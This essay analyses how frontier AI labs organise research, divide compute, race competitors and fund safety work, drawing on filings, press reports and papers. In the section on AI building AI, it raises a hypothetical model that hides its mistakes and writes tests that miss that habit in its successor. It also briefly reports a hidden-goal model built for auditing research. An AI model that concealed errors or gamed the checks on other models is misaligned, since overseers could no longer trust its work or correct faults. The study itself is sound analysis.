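Wu and colleagues found that, among papers published between 2008 and 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may prefer cautious proposals, or that teams may stick to their plans because they have to answer to their funders. The small group Zuckerberg plans at Meta could have the same problem, because it would have to account for a few billion dollars.

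### Total staff and core researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, which raised the number of possible pairs of employees 32-fold, from about 441,000 to 14 million.

According to IBTimes UK, the workforce grew by about 170% in the last twelve months of that period. This implies that Anthropic had about 1,960 employees in September 2025, and that at least 63% of its employees a year later had joined since then. If newcomers learn the company's unwritten knowledge from people who were there before them, each longer-serving employee had about 1.7 newcomers to teach.

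But many of the new employees were not researchers, and those in sales rarely needed to know why a training run had failed. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to triple its international staff that year and make its applied AI team, which works with customers, five times larger.

Suppose core researchers, the people who choose and run the experiments behind the next model, made up half of the staff in 2024. If their share fell to a quarter by 2026, their number nearly tripled, from 470 to 1,325. If it stayed at half, their number grew to 2,650. The total headcount is consistent with both cases, and it is weak evidence of how many people have to understand the whole system.

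Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of how much work a company can do. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic's earlier figure, for the typical engineer in the second quarter, was eight times. Some of the difference may come from a few engineers running many agents at once, who would pull up the average.

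Mint also notes that Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. This is better evidence of demand for Claude than of how well the company organises its research.

### Research, engineering and safety groups

OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same job title, "member of technical staff". Research and engineering overlap because testing an idea on a very large model is itself an engineering project.

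A company can put researchers and engineers in separate groups. This lets researchers spend a year on an idea without stopping to make repairs whenever a product breaks. But engineers may have to rewrite the researchers' code before anyone can use it, and the researchers may be slow to learn that their idea fails at scale. In a combined group they would learn this sooner, though urgent work for customers could leave no time for projects that take longer than a few months.

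Microsoft went unusually far in separating the development of models from their sale. For about six years it relied on OpenAI to develop frontier models and concentrated on selling them to businesses. Fletcher and Khan think this limited its contribution to general AI, and that it would have been better placed to build its own frontier models if it had kept up a research programme during the partnership. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team in 2025.

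Anthropic had a separate leader for each kind of work in late 2025, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Rahul Patil, the chief technology officer, ran all of engineering. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, directed long-term research, and Jan Leike led alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Staff under different leaders may still work on the same model every day, so the groups are not necessarily separate in practice.

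One advantage of separating safety staff from the people who build the model is that the two groups are less likely to miss the same faults. Suppose each group would miss 20% of dangerous faults. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the faults will get past both groups, but if they work so closely that they share every assumption, the full 20% will.

A safety researcher who works with the product team can notice a problem early, when it is cheap to fix. A separate safety team may first see the model when it is nearly finished and a delay would cost millions. The separate team also needs its own compute and the authority to stop a release, and managers can quickly close it down.

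OpenAI broke up its superalignment team less than a year after announcing it, and said it was moving the work into other research groups. Fletcher and Khan see this as a sign that safety work at OpenAI is fragile when it competes with product deadlines. They may be right, but OpenAI would also have closed the team if it had sincerely decided to integrate its safety work. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know how many people did this work before and after, how much compute they had, and whether they could still delay a release.

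Fletcher and Khan also criticise xAI for having no safety research programme. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one about a month later. This suggests that where a safety team sits in a company matters less than whether the company has one that can delay a release. No one appears to have compared how many faults labs catch under different safety team arrangements.

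### Age, sex and birthplace

The table compares AI researchers in universities and industry in the United States, using figures from Akcigit and colleagues' study of employment records. The figures for age and the share of women run from the early 2000s to about 2020, and those for pay compare 2001–2010 with 2011–2021.

| | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Median age | 42 → 42 | 39 → 37 |
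| Women as a share of AI researchers | 16% → 29% | 19% → 23% |
| Women as a share of top earners | 8% → 18% | 11% → 12% |
| Women's average pay as a share of men's | 79% → 83% | 73% → 72% |

Women's share was slightly higher in industry than in universities at the start, but lower by the end. The pay figures are simple averages, so they don't compare women and men in the same job. Part of the gap could come from differences in seniority, specialism or employer. But women's share of the top earners in industry hardly changed over two decades in which top pay more than tripled, so most of the people who benefited were men.

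Because the median age in industry is low, many researchers there began their careers as deep learning was taking over. A 37-year-old in 2020 would typically have finished a doctorate in about 2012, when AlexNet appeared. Half of the researchers in industry were younger than 37, and many of them have probably never worked seriously on anything but deep learning.

The share of industry researchers born in the United States fell from 51% in the first decade to 45% in the second, even though their number more than doubled. The total number of AI researchers in industry grew from about 7,500 to 18,000. The share born in China rose from 15% to 19%, and the share born in India from 8% to 10%. Birthplace is different from nationality, since someone born in Shanghai may have been an American citizen since childhood.

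### Nationality and visas

More recent figures also show how much American AI research depends on people from abroad. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers with papers at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Among the leading researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Like other studies of authors, this one misses most engineers at frontier labs.

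Evidence about particular labs is much thinner. An unverified list of 44 people at Meta's superintelligence laboratory circulated online in July 2025. The investor who posted it said that half came from China and 40% had worked at OpenAI. DeepSeek's staff have very different backgrounds. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers named on its papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China.

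Visa rules can affect which employer a foreign researcher chooses. Roach and Skrentny found in 2019 that foreigners with American doctorates were about as likely as Americans to apply to start-ups and receive offers, but much less likely to join one. A large company has lawyers who regularly handle visas and is unlikely to go bankrupt while an application is pending.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new petitions for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. Officials later said the fee would not apply to most people already in the country. A frontier lab can easily afford the fee for someone it pays $1 million a year, but it is more than a university pays most postdocs in a year. The fee may therefore push foreign researchers towards the richest companies, though it could also push them towards employers in London, Toronto or Beijing.

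### Disciplines and earlier employers

The leaders of frontier labs vary more in their disciplines than in their previous employers. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Observer reports that Daniela Amodei began in political campaigns and that Patil had worked at Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Executives are easy to trace, but they may not be typical of the several thousand people below them.

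The founders of newer AI companies had mostly worked at a few of the same places, as this table drawn from Fletcher and Khan's account shows. Google Brain was Google's deep-learning group until it merged with DeepMind in 2023.

| Company | Founders | Earlier employers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others | Google Brain, OpenAI |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Google Brain, OpenAI |
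| xAI | Igor Babuschkin, Kyle Kosic and others | Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and others | Google Brain, OpenAI |
| Mistral AI | Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix | Google DeepMind, Meta |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Meta |

### Does an insular network narrow the designs?

Fletcher and Khan argue that because the same people circulate among a few frontier labs, the labs develop similar habits. The labs then build similar models, test them in similar ways and avoid unfamiliar methods that might perform worse at first. If this is right, the small number of people involved limits which kinds of general AI anyone tries to build.

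Their main evidence is a map of about 60 named people, mostly leaders, and about 40 organisations, with lines showing jobs, research collaborations and investments. OpenAI is at the centre, and many of its early researchers came from Google Brain. They add that people move often. The founders of Thinking Machines Lab had spent an average of three to four years at OpenAI.

Early in their paper, Fletcher and Khan call the idea that habits converge a hypothesis. Later they say that the network analysis confirms that the ecosystem is "deeply insular", and conclude that this constrains the range of designs. The map is good evidence that the leaders of these companies know one another, but much weaker evidence that this affects their designs, because it contains no information about designs.

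They also chose the companies for their importance, and then looked at who runs them. The leaders of any young industry might look just as closely connected. A similar map of biotechnology or chip design would show whether AI is unusual.

Fletcher and Khan give two partial counterexamples. Mistral's founders came from the European offices of DeepMind and Meta, and LeCun started AMI Labs to pursue an alternative to scaling up transformers. Neither case clearly supports the theory. Mistral's founders were outside the OpenAI circle but still built transformer-based language models. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta, close to the centre of the industry, but didn't come to share the industry's confidence in scaling.

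DeepSeek is an even harder case for the idea that personal ties make labs' designs converge. Most of its researchers had never worked in the United States and had few personal ties to OpenAI or Google Brain, yet they too built large language models on the transformer. They had read the same papers. If published papers are enough to make labs converge, adding new people to the network may not make the designs more varied.

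The labs might also build similar systems for other reasons. The transformer works well and suits the chips that Nvidia sells to almost everyone. Scale AI supplied training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the same time. A lab's choice of design could also influence who it hires, rather than the reverse, since a company that has already decided to train a large transformer will hire people who have done it before, and most of them have worked at OpenAI or Google.

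Fletcher and Khan also say that the network lacks researchers trained in fields such as cognitive science. This is too strong, since Hassabis has such training. They could reasonably reply that a few such people have little influence when most of their colleagues learned the same methods at the same companies.

A causal test would need a record of what each lab tried, including abandoned experiments, because different research may lead to similar finished products. It would also need something that changed who joined a lab for reasons unrelated to the lab's plans. The H-1B visa lottery, which the United States used for years to choose among applicants, might provide this. Some labs would have gained a researcher from OpenAI or Google Brain by chance, and others would have lost one.

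Suppose that 20% of experiments initially test designs other than the transformer, both at labs whose recruit won a visa and at labs whose recruit did not. Two years later, the share is 12% in the first group and 15% in the second. The recruits' estimated effect would be the additional fall of three percentage points. A researcher would need many such cases, because a lab's plans can change for other reasons, but there are only a few frontier labs. It might be easier to start with the hundreds of smaller AI companies that hire from them, though these companies would still have to disclose their failed experiments.

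## How company strategy selects the research approach

Most employees join a frontier lab after its leaders have decided how to try to build general AI. They are hired to carry out that plan and have little reason to propose a different one.

### Dividing up the chips

Executives influence a company's research by deciding who gets the chips to test ideas. Business Insider reported in October 2025 that Sam Altman and other senior executives at OpenAI split the compute between research and products, and that the chief scientist and head of research divided the research share among teams. Greg Brockman described the process as "pain and suffering". Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent much more on research compute in 2024 than the final training runs of its released models needed, so most of the research share went on experiments. The split therefore largely determines which ideas the company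 tests.

It's easy to pick the wrong method, because one that does worse in a small test may do better in a large one. In a hypothetical example, method A gets 10% of a set of problems wrong, and its error rate falls by a tenth whenever its compute rises tenfold. Method B gets 15% wrong, but its error rate falls by a quarter with each tenfold rise. With 100 times as much compute, A is still slightly better (8.1% wrong against 8.4%). With 1,000 times as much, B is clearly better (6.3% against 7.3%).

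A manager who sees only the small test will give most of the chips to A. A year later, A's team has a large, polished model and B's team still has a small one, which looks like proof that the manager was right.

Hiring and promotion make a company's choice of research approach A over approach B harder to reverse. The company recruits engineers who can run A's enormous training jobs. After the head of A's team delivers a product, she is promoted and helps allocate next year's chips. She may be fair-minded, but she understands A's problems and has to rely on what others tell her about B's promise.

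### OpenAI's commitment to scaling

In its early years OpenAI tried several routes to general AI. It trained agents to play the video game Dota 2, taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, and built language models. The language models grew quickly, from about 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in the first GPT in 2018 to 1.5 billion in GPT-2 in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3 in 2020.

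A few months before GPT-3, Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and others working with OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and measured each one's loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. If a developer divides compute C sensibly between a larger model and more training, the loss L follows

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% reduction. A thousand times as much reduces it by 29%. These gains are small for the money, but they are predictable, which matters a great deal when planning a company. A larger training run mostly requires buying chips and hiring engineers, whereas nobody can promise investors a brilliant new idea by a set date. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company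 was still taking a risk, though, because the loss doesn't determine which abilities a model will have.

OpenAI's strategy changed how it was organised and funded. Until then a nonprofit, it set up a profit-making arm in March 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for compute and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics team, which co-founder Wojciech Zaremba explained by saying that research went much faster in fields with plenty of data. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, Microsoft reportedly agreed to invest a further $10 billion.

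OpenAI's success brought in money, which paid for more work on the same method. But GPT-2 came out before Microsoft's first investment, so the money reinforced an approach that had already begun to work. Investors are supposed to back what works, but the danger is that they learn nothing about methods that never received the chips needed to test them.

OpenAI has also changed what it scales. Its o1 model of 2024 relied on extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and on more computation while answering. The company later rebuilt a robotics team. Ilya Sutskever, once among OpenAI's strongest advocates of scaling, said in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

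Amodei and Kaplan took the method with them when they helped found Anthropic. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, and had raised $141.1 billion since its founding. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company's growth strategy includes reinvesting revenue in research, talent and computing.

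Anthropic has also made long-term spending commitments. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts the company's contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the obligations equal more than 13 years of revenue. A company that has promised to pay for this much computing has a strong reason to prefer research that uses it.

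### Reorganisations at Google and Meta

Until April 2023, Google had two large AI laboratories. Google Brain, where researchers had a lot of freedom to choose projects, helped produce the transformer. DeepMind, in London, was known for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Researchers at both laboratories were also training very large language models.

In spring 2022, DeepMind and another Google group published papers about a week apart. DeepMind's paper, on a model called Chinchilla, showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. The best results came from training on roughly 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter. The other group's paper presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per parameter. If the two groups had worked more closely, Google might have got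 a better model for the same money.

The Chinchilla result is an argument for keeping separate laboratories. It corrected the advice in OpenAI's 2020 paper to spend most extra compute on a larger model, which many developers had followed. A single team that had already settled on that plan might not have checked it.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain and DeepMind five months after ChatGPT appeared, put Demis Hassabis in charge and pooled their compute. The two teams worked together on Gemini, which Google released in December 2023. The merged laboratory continued its work on proteins, mathematics and simulated worlds, so the merger mainly narrowed Google's work on language models.

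Meta took longer to change course. Yann LeCun founded its FAIR laboratory in 2013 to do open research with few product deadlines. FAIR built the first Llama language model, which Meta released in February 2023, the same month it set up a separate product group for generative AI. Soon after Llama 4's poor reception in April 2025, Mark Zuckerberg began hiring for his superintelligence laboratory. In August Meta made FAIR one of four parts of the new organisation. In October it cut about 600 AI jobs, some of them at FAIR, but spared the small group of highly paid recruits who were training its largest models.

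LeCun, who left around the end of the year, had argued for years that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. In a *Financial Times* interview in January 2026, he complained that the new recruits believed in them completely. The reorganisation probably made Meta a less attractive place for his research, but it may not have been what drove him out. He had stopped running FAIR in 2018 and published his alternative plan in 2022, both before the reorganisation. When he announced his departure, he pointed out that the work had uses outside Meta's business, which is a reason to leave even a sympathetic employer.

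When Google combined its laboratories, it put the head of one of them in charge, whereas Meta put a newcomer, Alexandr Wang, above FAIR. Google's choice may have made the change easier for its researchers, but two companies are too few to tell.

### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Even senior researchers can lose an argument over compute. Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, left Google in 2021 after it decided not to release a chatbot he had developed, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a deal with Character.AI that brought him back, and he became a co-leader of Gemini.

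Less than two years later, he wrote to one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project. Mint reports that he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI to research model* (Chang, 2026) describes his new job as research into how to build models.

This establishes the order of events, but not that he left because of the cut. In the statements quoted by The Standard's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, Shazeer praised his colleagues at Google and said he was excited about OpenAI, and neither he nor Google mentioned compute. Altman said he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, so OpenAI may have made him an attractive offer regardless of what Google did. The cut and the departure could also have had the same cause. If Google's managers had lost faith in his plans,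 that could have led them to move the chips elsewhere and led him to leave, even if his team could have managed with fewer chips.

A private message from the time explaining his decision would be much better evidence. So would a comparison of many teams showing that people whose compute fell left more often than similar people whose compute didn't.

### Has AI research narrowed?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos examined this in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020). They took papers from a large preprint site, used software to sort them into topics according to the words in their abstracts, and measured how diverse the topics were. One of their measures adds up, over every pair of different topics,

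p₁ × p₂ × d,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two topics' shares of the research and d is how different they are. Diversity is therefore higher when a field divides its attention between logic and robotics than when it divides it between two kinds of neural network.

Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research stagnated in the years before 2020, even though the number of papers grew fast. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence on other research. Companies concentrated on deep learning that needed large amounts of data and compute, and worked less on other methods, health and the social effects of AI.

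Stagnation here means that the range stopped growing, which is a weaker result than the title might suggest. The sorting also depends on vocabulary, so very different ideas could look alike if they were described in the same fashionable words. Secret research doesn't appear. Deep learning was spreading through universities over the same years and may have attracted both groups because it worked, so the comparison can't show that companies caused the narrowing.

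Sara Hooker's essay "The Hardware Lottery" (2020) describes how a method might work better than its rivals because it suits the available hardware, without being a better idea. The main techniques for training deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but they ran slowly until researchers started using graphics chips designed for video games. Hooker recounts that Google used 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and that within about a year other researchers had done the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

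Chip makers now design their products for deep learning, so an unusual method may run slowly even if it needs fewer calculations. If a method needs half as many calculations but current chips perform them at a tenth of the speed, it will take five times as long, and a manager could reasonably reject it. Someone could design a better chip for the method, but companies are unlikely to pay for one when the method has had no successes.

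Hooker's examples are good evidence that hardware can delay a useful idea for decades. But we can't use them to estimate how many better ideas are being delayed now, because ideas that would never have worked are also missing from the record.

### Companies founded on other approaches

Investors have recently put large sums into companies that doubt the standard approach, mostly because of who founded them. The table gives the amounts that the companies had announced or the press had reported by spring 2026.

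| Company | Founder | Approach | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Mostly secret | About $3 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | Models of three-dimensional space | About $1.2 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning from experience instead of human data | About $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | Models that learn how the physical world behaves | About $1 billion |

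LeCun's method differs most clearly from that of a language model, which learns by predicting the next token. He wants a system to learn from video by predicting an abstract summary of what comes next. It would learn, for example, that a falling cup will probably break, but it wouldn't try to predict where every splinter lands.

This funding is evidence against the claim that the industry supports only one approach. But the four companies together had raised about $6 billion, less than a twentieth of what Anthropic has raised. Their founders were also already famous, mostly for work in deep learning, and a doctoral student with an equally good idea would not have raised a billion dollars.

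The four companies break less with the past than they may seem to. As far as they have disclosed, all still use neural networks, and they buy much the same chips as everyone else. World Labs released a product in 2025 that generates three-dimensional scenes, but as of late 2026 none of the four appears to have released a general-purpose system that rivals the leading language models. That is only weak evidence against their approaches so far, because AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are very young and expected to spend years on research.

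### A model of a race

Companies may also stick to the fastest known method and spend less on making it safe because they fear losing to a competitor. *Racing to the precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), gives a simple mathematical model of this.

In the model, n teams compete to build general AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

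Say that team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 1. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4, and B can win by choosing a level just below 0.2. B would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to losing and getting nothing. A therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. B could match that score only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. A wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. In general, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

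The result is different when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than losing. Against that, it loses δ in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when

s = μ/(n × e),

again with a maximum of 1. The table shows the average chance of disaster when e is 1.

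| Teams | μ = 1, nobody knows | μ = 1, everybody knows | μ = 4, nobody knows | μ = 4, everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 60% | 65% |

Adding teams raises the risk because the leader is then usually only a little ahead of the next team. Information can also raise the risk. When μ is 4, differences in capability matter much more than differences in safety, so two teams that know nothing about their capabilities have little to gain from skipping precautions and take them all. If they learn that they are almost level, the leader has to cut its safety level sharply to stay ahead.

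Lower enmity greatly reduces the risk. With two teams and μ at 1, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk from 50% to zero if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and from 67% to 42% if they know everyone's. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but when teams know only their own capability and hardly mind losing (e is 0.1), a third team lowers it slightly, from 39% to 37.5%, because the winner of three is on average more capable and can be more cautious.

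### How real companies differ from the model

The model has one winner, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading AI systems and have repeatedly overtaken one another. Coming second can still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so a company has less reason to risk everything to be first.

Safety work does not always slow a company down. Some of it makes products better, and a dangerous AI system can drive away customers. Companies can also increase their capability by buying chips or hiring a rival's staff, whereas each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model keeps the capability it was randomly assigned. Governments can require precautions too, but in the model each team chooses its own.

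Most of these differences make the model too pessimistic, but others make it too optimistic. For example, a losing company could cause a disaster before anyone wins, and several companies could each take a separate risk. Because of these differences, and because nobody has measured e for a real company, the percentages in the table are no use as forecasts.

Anthropic's leaders reason about pauses in a similar way, though. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Kaplan gave TIME the company's usual reason, that a lone pause would only change who is ahead. The newsletter called the argument coherent but noted that every participant in an arms race has used it. Four months later Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. Its position is consistent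 with the model, in which a team that slows down alone loses.

### One merged project

If extra teams make the race more dangerous, merging them is an obvious remedy. OpenAI committed to a version of this in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project comes close to general AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and help it instead.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the arguments for and against combining all Western AGI work. A single project wouldn't have to race other Western companies. It could pool their chips and perhaps get far enough ahead of China to slow down at the most dangerous point. It would also have fewer security systems for spies to attack and more money to strengthen them.

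If a government merged its country's AI projects into one, China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up, or by trying harder to steal the models. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. Teams inside one project can still compete with each other. Forethought points out that companies sometimes compete to be safer, for example by looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to appear responsible.

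Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival able to expose its misconduct, and less need to sell its best systems. It would probably be closely tied to the American government, which could make it easier for a small group to seize control. Rules could limit this, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, but the people in charge could later drop those rules, whereas competition is harder to end. Forethought thinks a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses that it is very unsure.

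The race model can't settle this, because it counts any safe success as equally good no matter who controls the result, and it leaves out the choice of method. In a single project, one set of leaders would divide the chips between methods like A and B. If they stopped B too early, there would be no other large Western laboratory to try it. They could deliberately fund several approaches, as Google did for years, but Google stopped running two laboratories once it felt threatened.

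### Commercial incentives and safety research

Competition also affects which safety problems companies work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigns each to one category.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
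| Working out how a model reasons from its internal numbers | 19 |
| Making models behave reliably on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Seven other topics combined | 11 |

The largest category also has the clearest commercial value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. By contrast, no papers were specifically about the risks of many AI systems interacting, and none were about limiting the harm from a model that a developer doesn't trust.

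Delaney and colleagues considered three commercial reasons to do safety research: reputation, regulation and more useful products. They identified three topics that companies had little reason to take up: interactions between systems, designing systems that are safe from the start, and deliberately building small examples of deceptive models to study.

The last prediction hasn't held up well. In 2025 Anthropic published a study in which it trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged teams of its researchers to discover it. Employees' values, which Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out of their analysis, may have mattered here, though such demonstrations also bring Anthropic a good deal of publicity.

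Published papers only partly show what companies do. Delaney and colleagues point out that a safety method which also improves a model may be too valuable to share with competitors, and that a paper on preventing misuse could help people evade those safeguards. Research on how a model reasons is easier to publish. Companies also withhold other kinds of research, and outsiders can rarely tell whether competition or safety mattered more. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size and training details, citing both reasons. In 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some commercially important papers for six months.

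How a company divides its compute is a better measure of its priorities, but companies seldom publish this. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, in one sample week in July, safety received 6% of its compute for AI research and development, and 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, in The Indian Express, reports these figures and adds that Anthropic told investors safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people. Anthropic didn't disclose how much it spends on safety.

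Even a low share of compute can be a large amount, and some safety work needs little. One week at one company also can't show a trend. But a company may not deliver the compute it promises. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's superalignment team never received the 20% the company had promised, and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. This puts pressure on safety researchers, who may get a few weeks to test each model before the next one arrives. Anthropic has some legal protection against shareholder pressure. It explains in its registration statement that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people and its stated purpose of developing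 AI responsibly. The law gives directors a lot of freedom in how they do this.

### Using AI to build AI

Anthropic's strategy goes beyond buying more chips. In *When AI builds itself*, the company describes a progression from people writing the code, to chatbots, to coding agents, and then to a possible future stage it calls "closing the loop", when agents could build and train the next models themselves. Mowshowitz interprets the registration statement to mean that closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. The company's spending and its use of Claude in research are consistent with his interpretation.

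The strategy gives Anthropic a reason to make its models good at programming and running experiments, because each improvement earns money from customers and helps build the next model. It may also favour the current method, transformers, because agents do best on work that can be scored, and there are thousands of small changes to transformers that they can test. Agents have far less material to learn from on a design nobody has built. But if agents make experiments much cheaper, a company could afford to test more unusual ideas. Which effect is larger will depend on what managers ask the agents to do.

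Anthropic warned investors that its use of AI in research "may cause the capabilities of our models to advance more rapidly" than its safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that a model could also pass its faults on to the models it helps build, where they would be hard to find. For example, if Claude had a subtle habit of hiding its mistakes and helped write the tests for its successor, those tests might miss the same habit.

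A registration statement is a poor guide to what a company truly expects, because lawyers include every risk they can think of in case investors sue over an omission, and executives want the opportunity to sound as large as possible. Anthropic was more specific in an amended version, where it said that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic had not found that any current model had passed the threshold, but admitted that it had sometimes been slow to notice when development sped up.

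Anthropic also said it does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. It is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. If Mowshowitz is right about the business plan, Anthropic will have to enforce that policy against the part of its strategy it considers most important for staying ahead.

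## What researchers can make their employers do

A company might keep to an inconvenient safety policy because its researchers insist on it. Executives can ignore most employees' views on strategy, but they need researchers to build the next model.

### Why leaving together is a stronger threat

A researcher's bargaining power depends on what she and her employer would each lose if she left. Few people can train the largest models, so a company takes a long time to replace someone who can, and rivals will usually hire her at once. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers.

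Researchers have more power when they act together. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers working on its next model, and each day of delay costs it $20 million. If one leaves, her colleagues cover most of her work and the model is two days late, which costs $40 million. If 50 leave, nobody has time to cover for them and the model is a year late. That costs $7.3 billion, or $146 million for each person who left.

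Few researchers want to resign alone. Someone who would leave with 49 colleagues may stay because she doubts they would join her. A letter that shows how many people have signed helps, because each signature makes it safer for the next person to sign.

A researcher may still keep quiet to protect her unvested shares or her visa. If she loses her job while on an H-1B, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her visa status or leave the country. Confidentiality rules also make it hard for her to persuade outsiders, because she can tell a reporter that a model worries her but can't show the test results.

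Staff may also disagree with each other, and if the other 50 researchers think the protesters are wrong, managers can rebuild the team around those 50. Automation helps managers too. If AI agents could do half the missing work, the delay might fall to six months and the cost to about $3.7 billion. However, a lab that relied on a handful of people to supervise thousands of agents would find those people very hard to replace.

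### The OpenAI crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's staff made the most effective threat of this kind in 2023, when a nonprofit board controlled the company. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned within hours.

By Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft. OpenAI employees then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. About 91% of employees eventually signed the letter.

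Microsoft's offer removed many of the usual obstacles to leaving. Staff would have had the same colleagues and boss, and Microsoft could sponsor visas. It also supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. OpenAI's directors risked being left with almost no staff.

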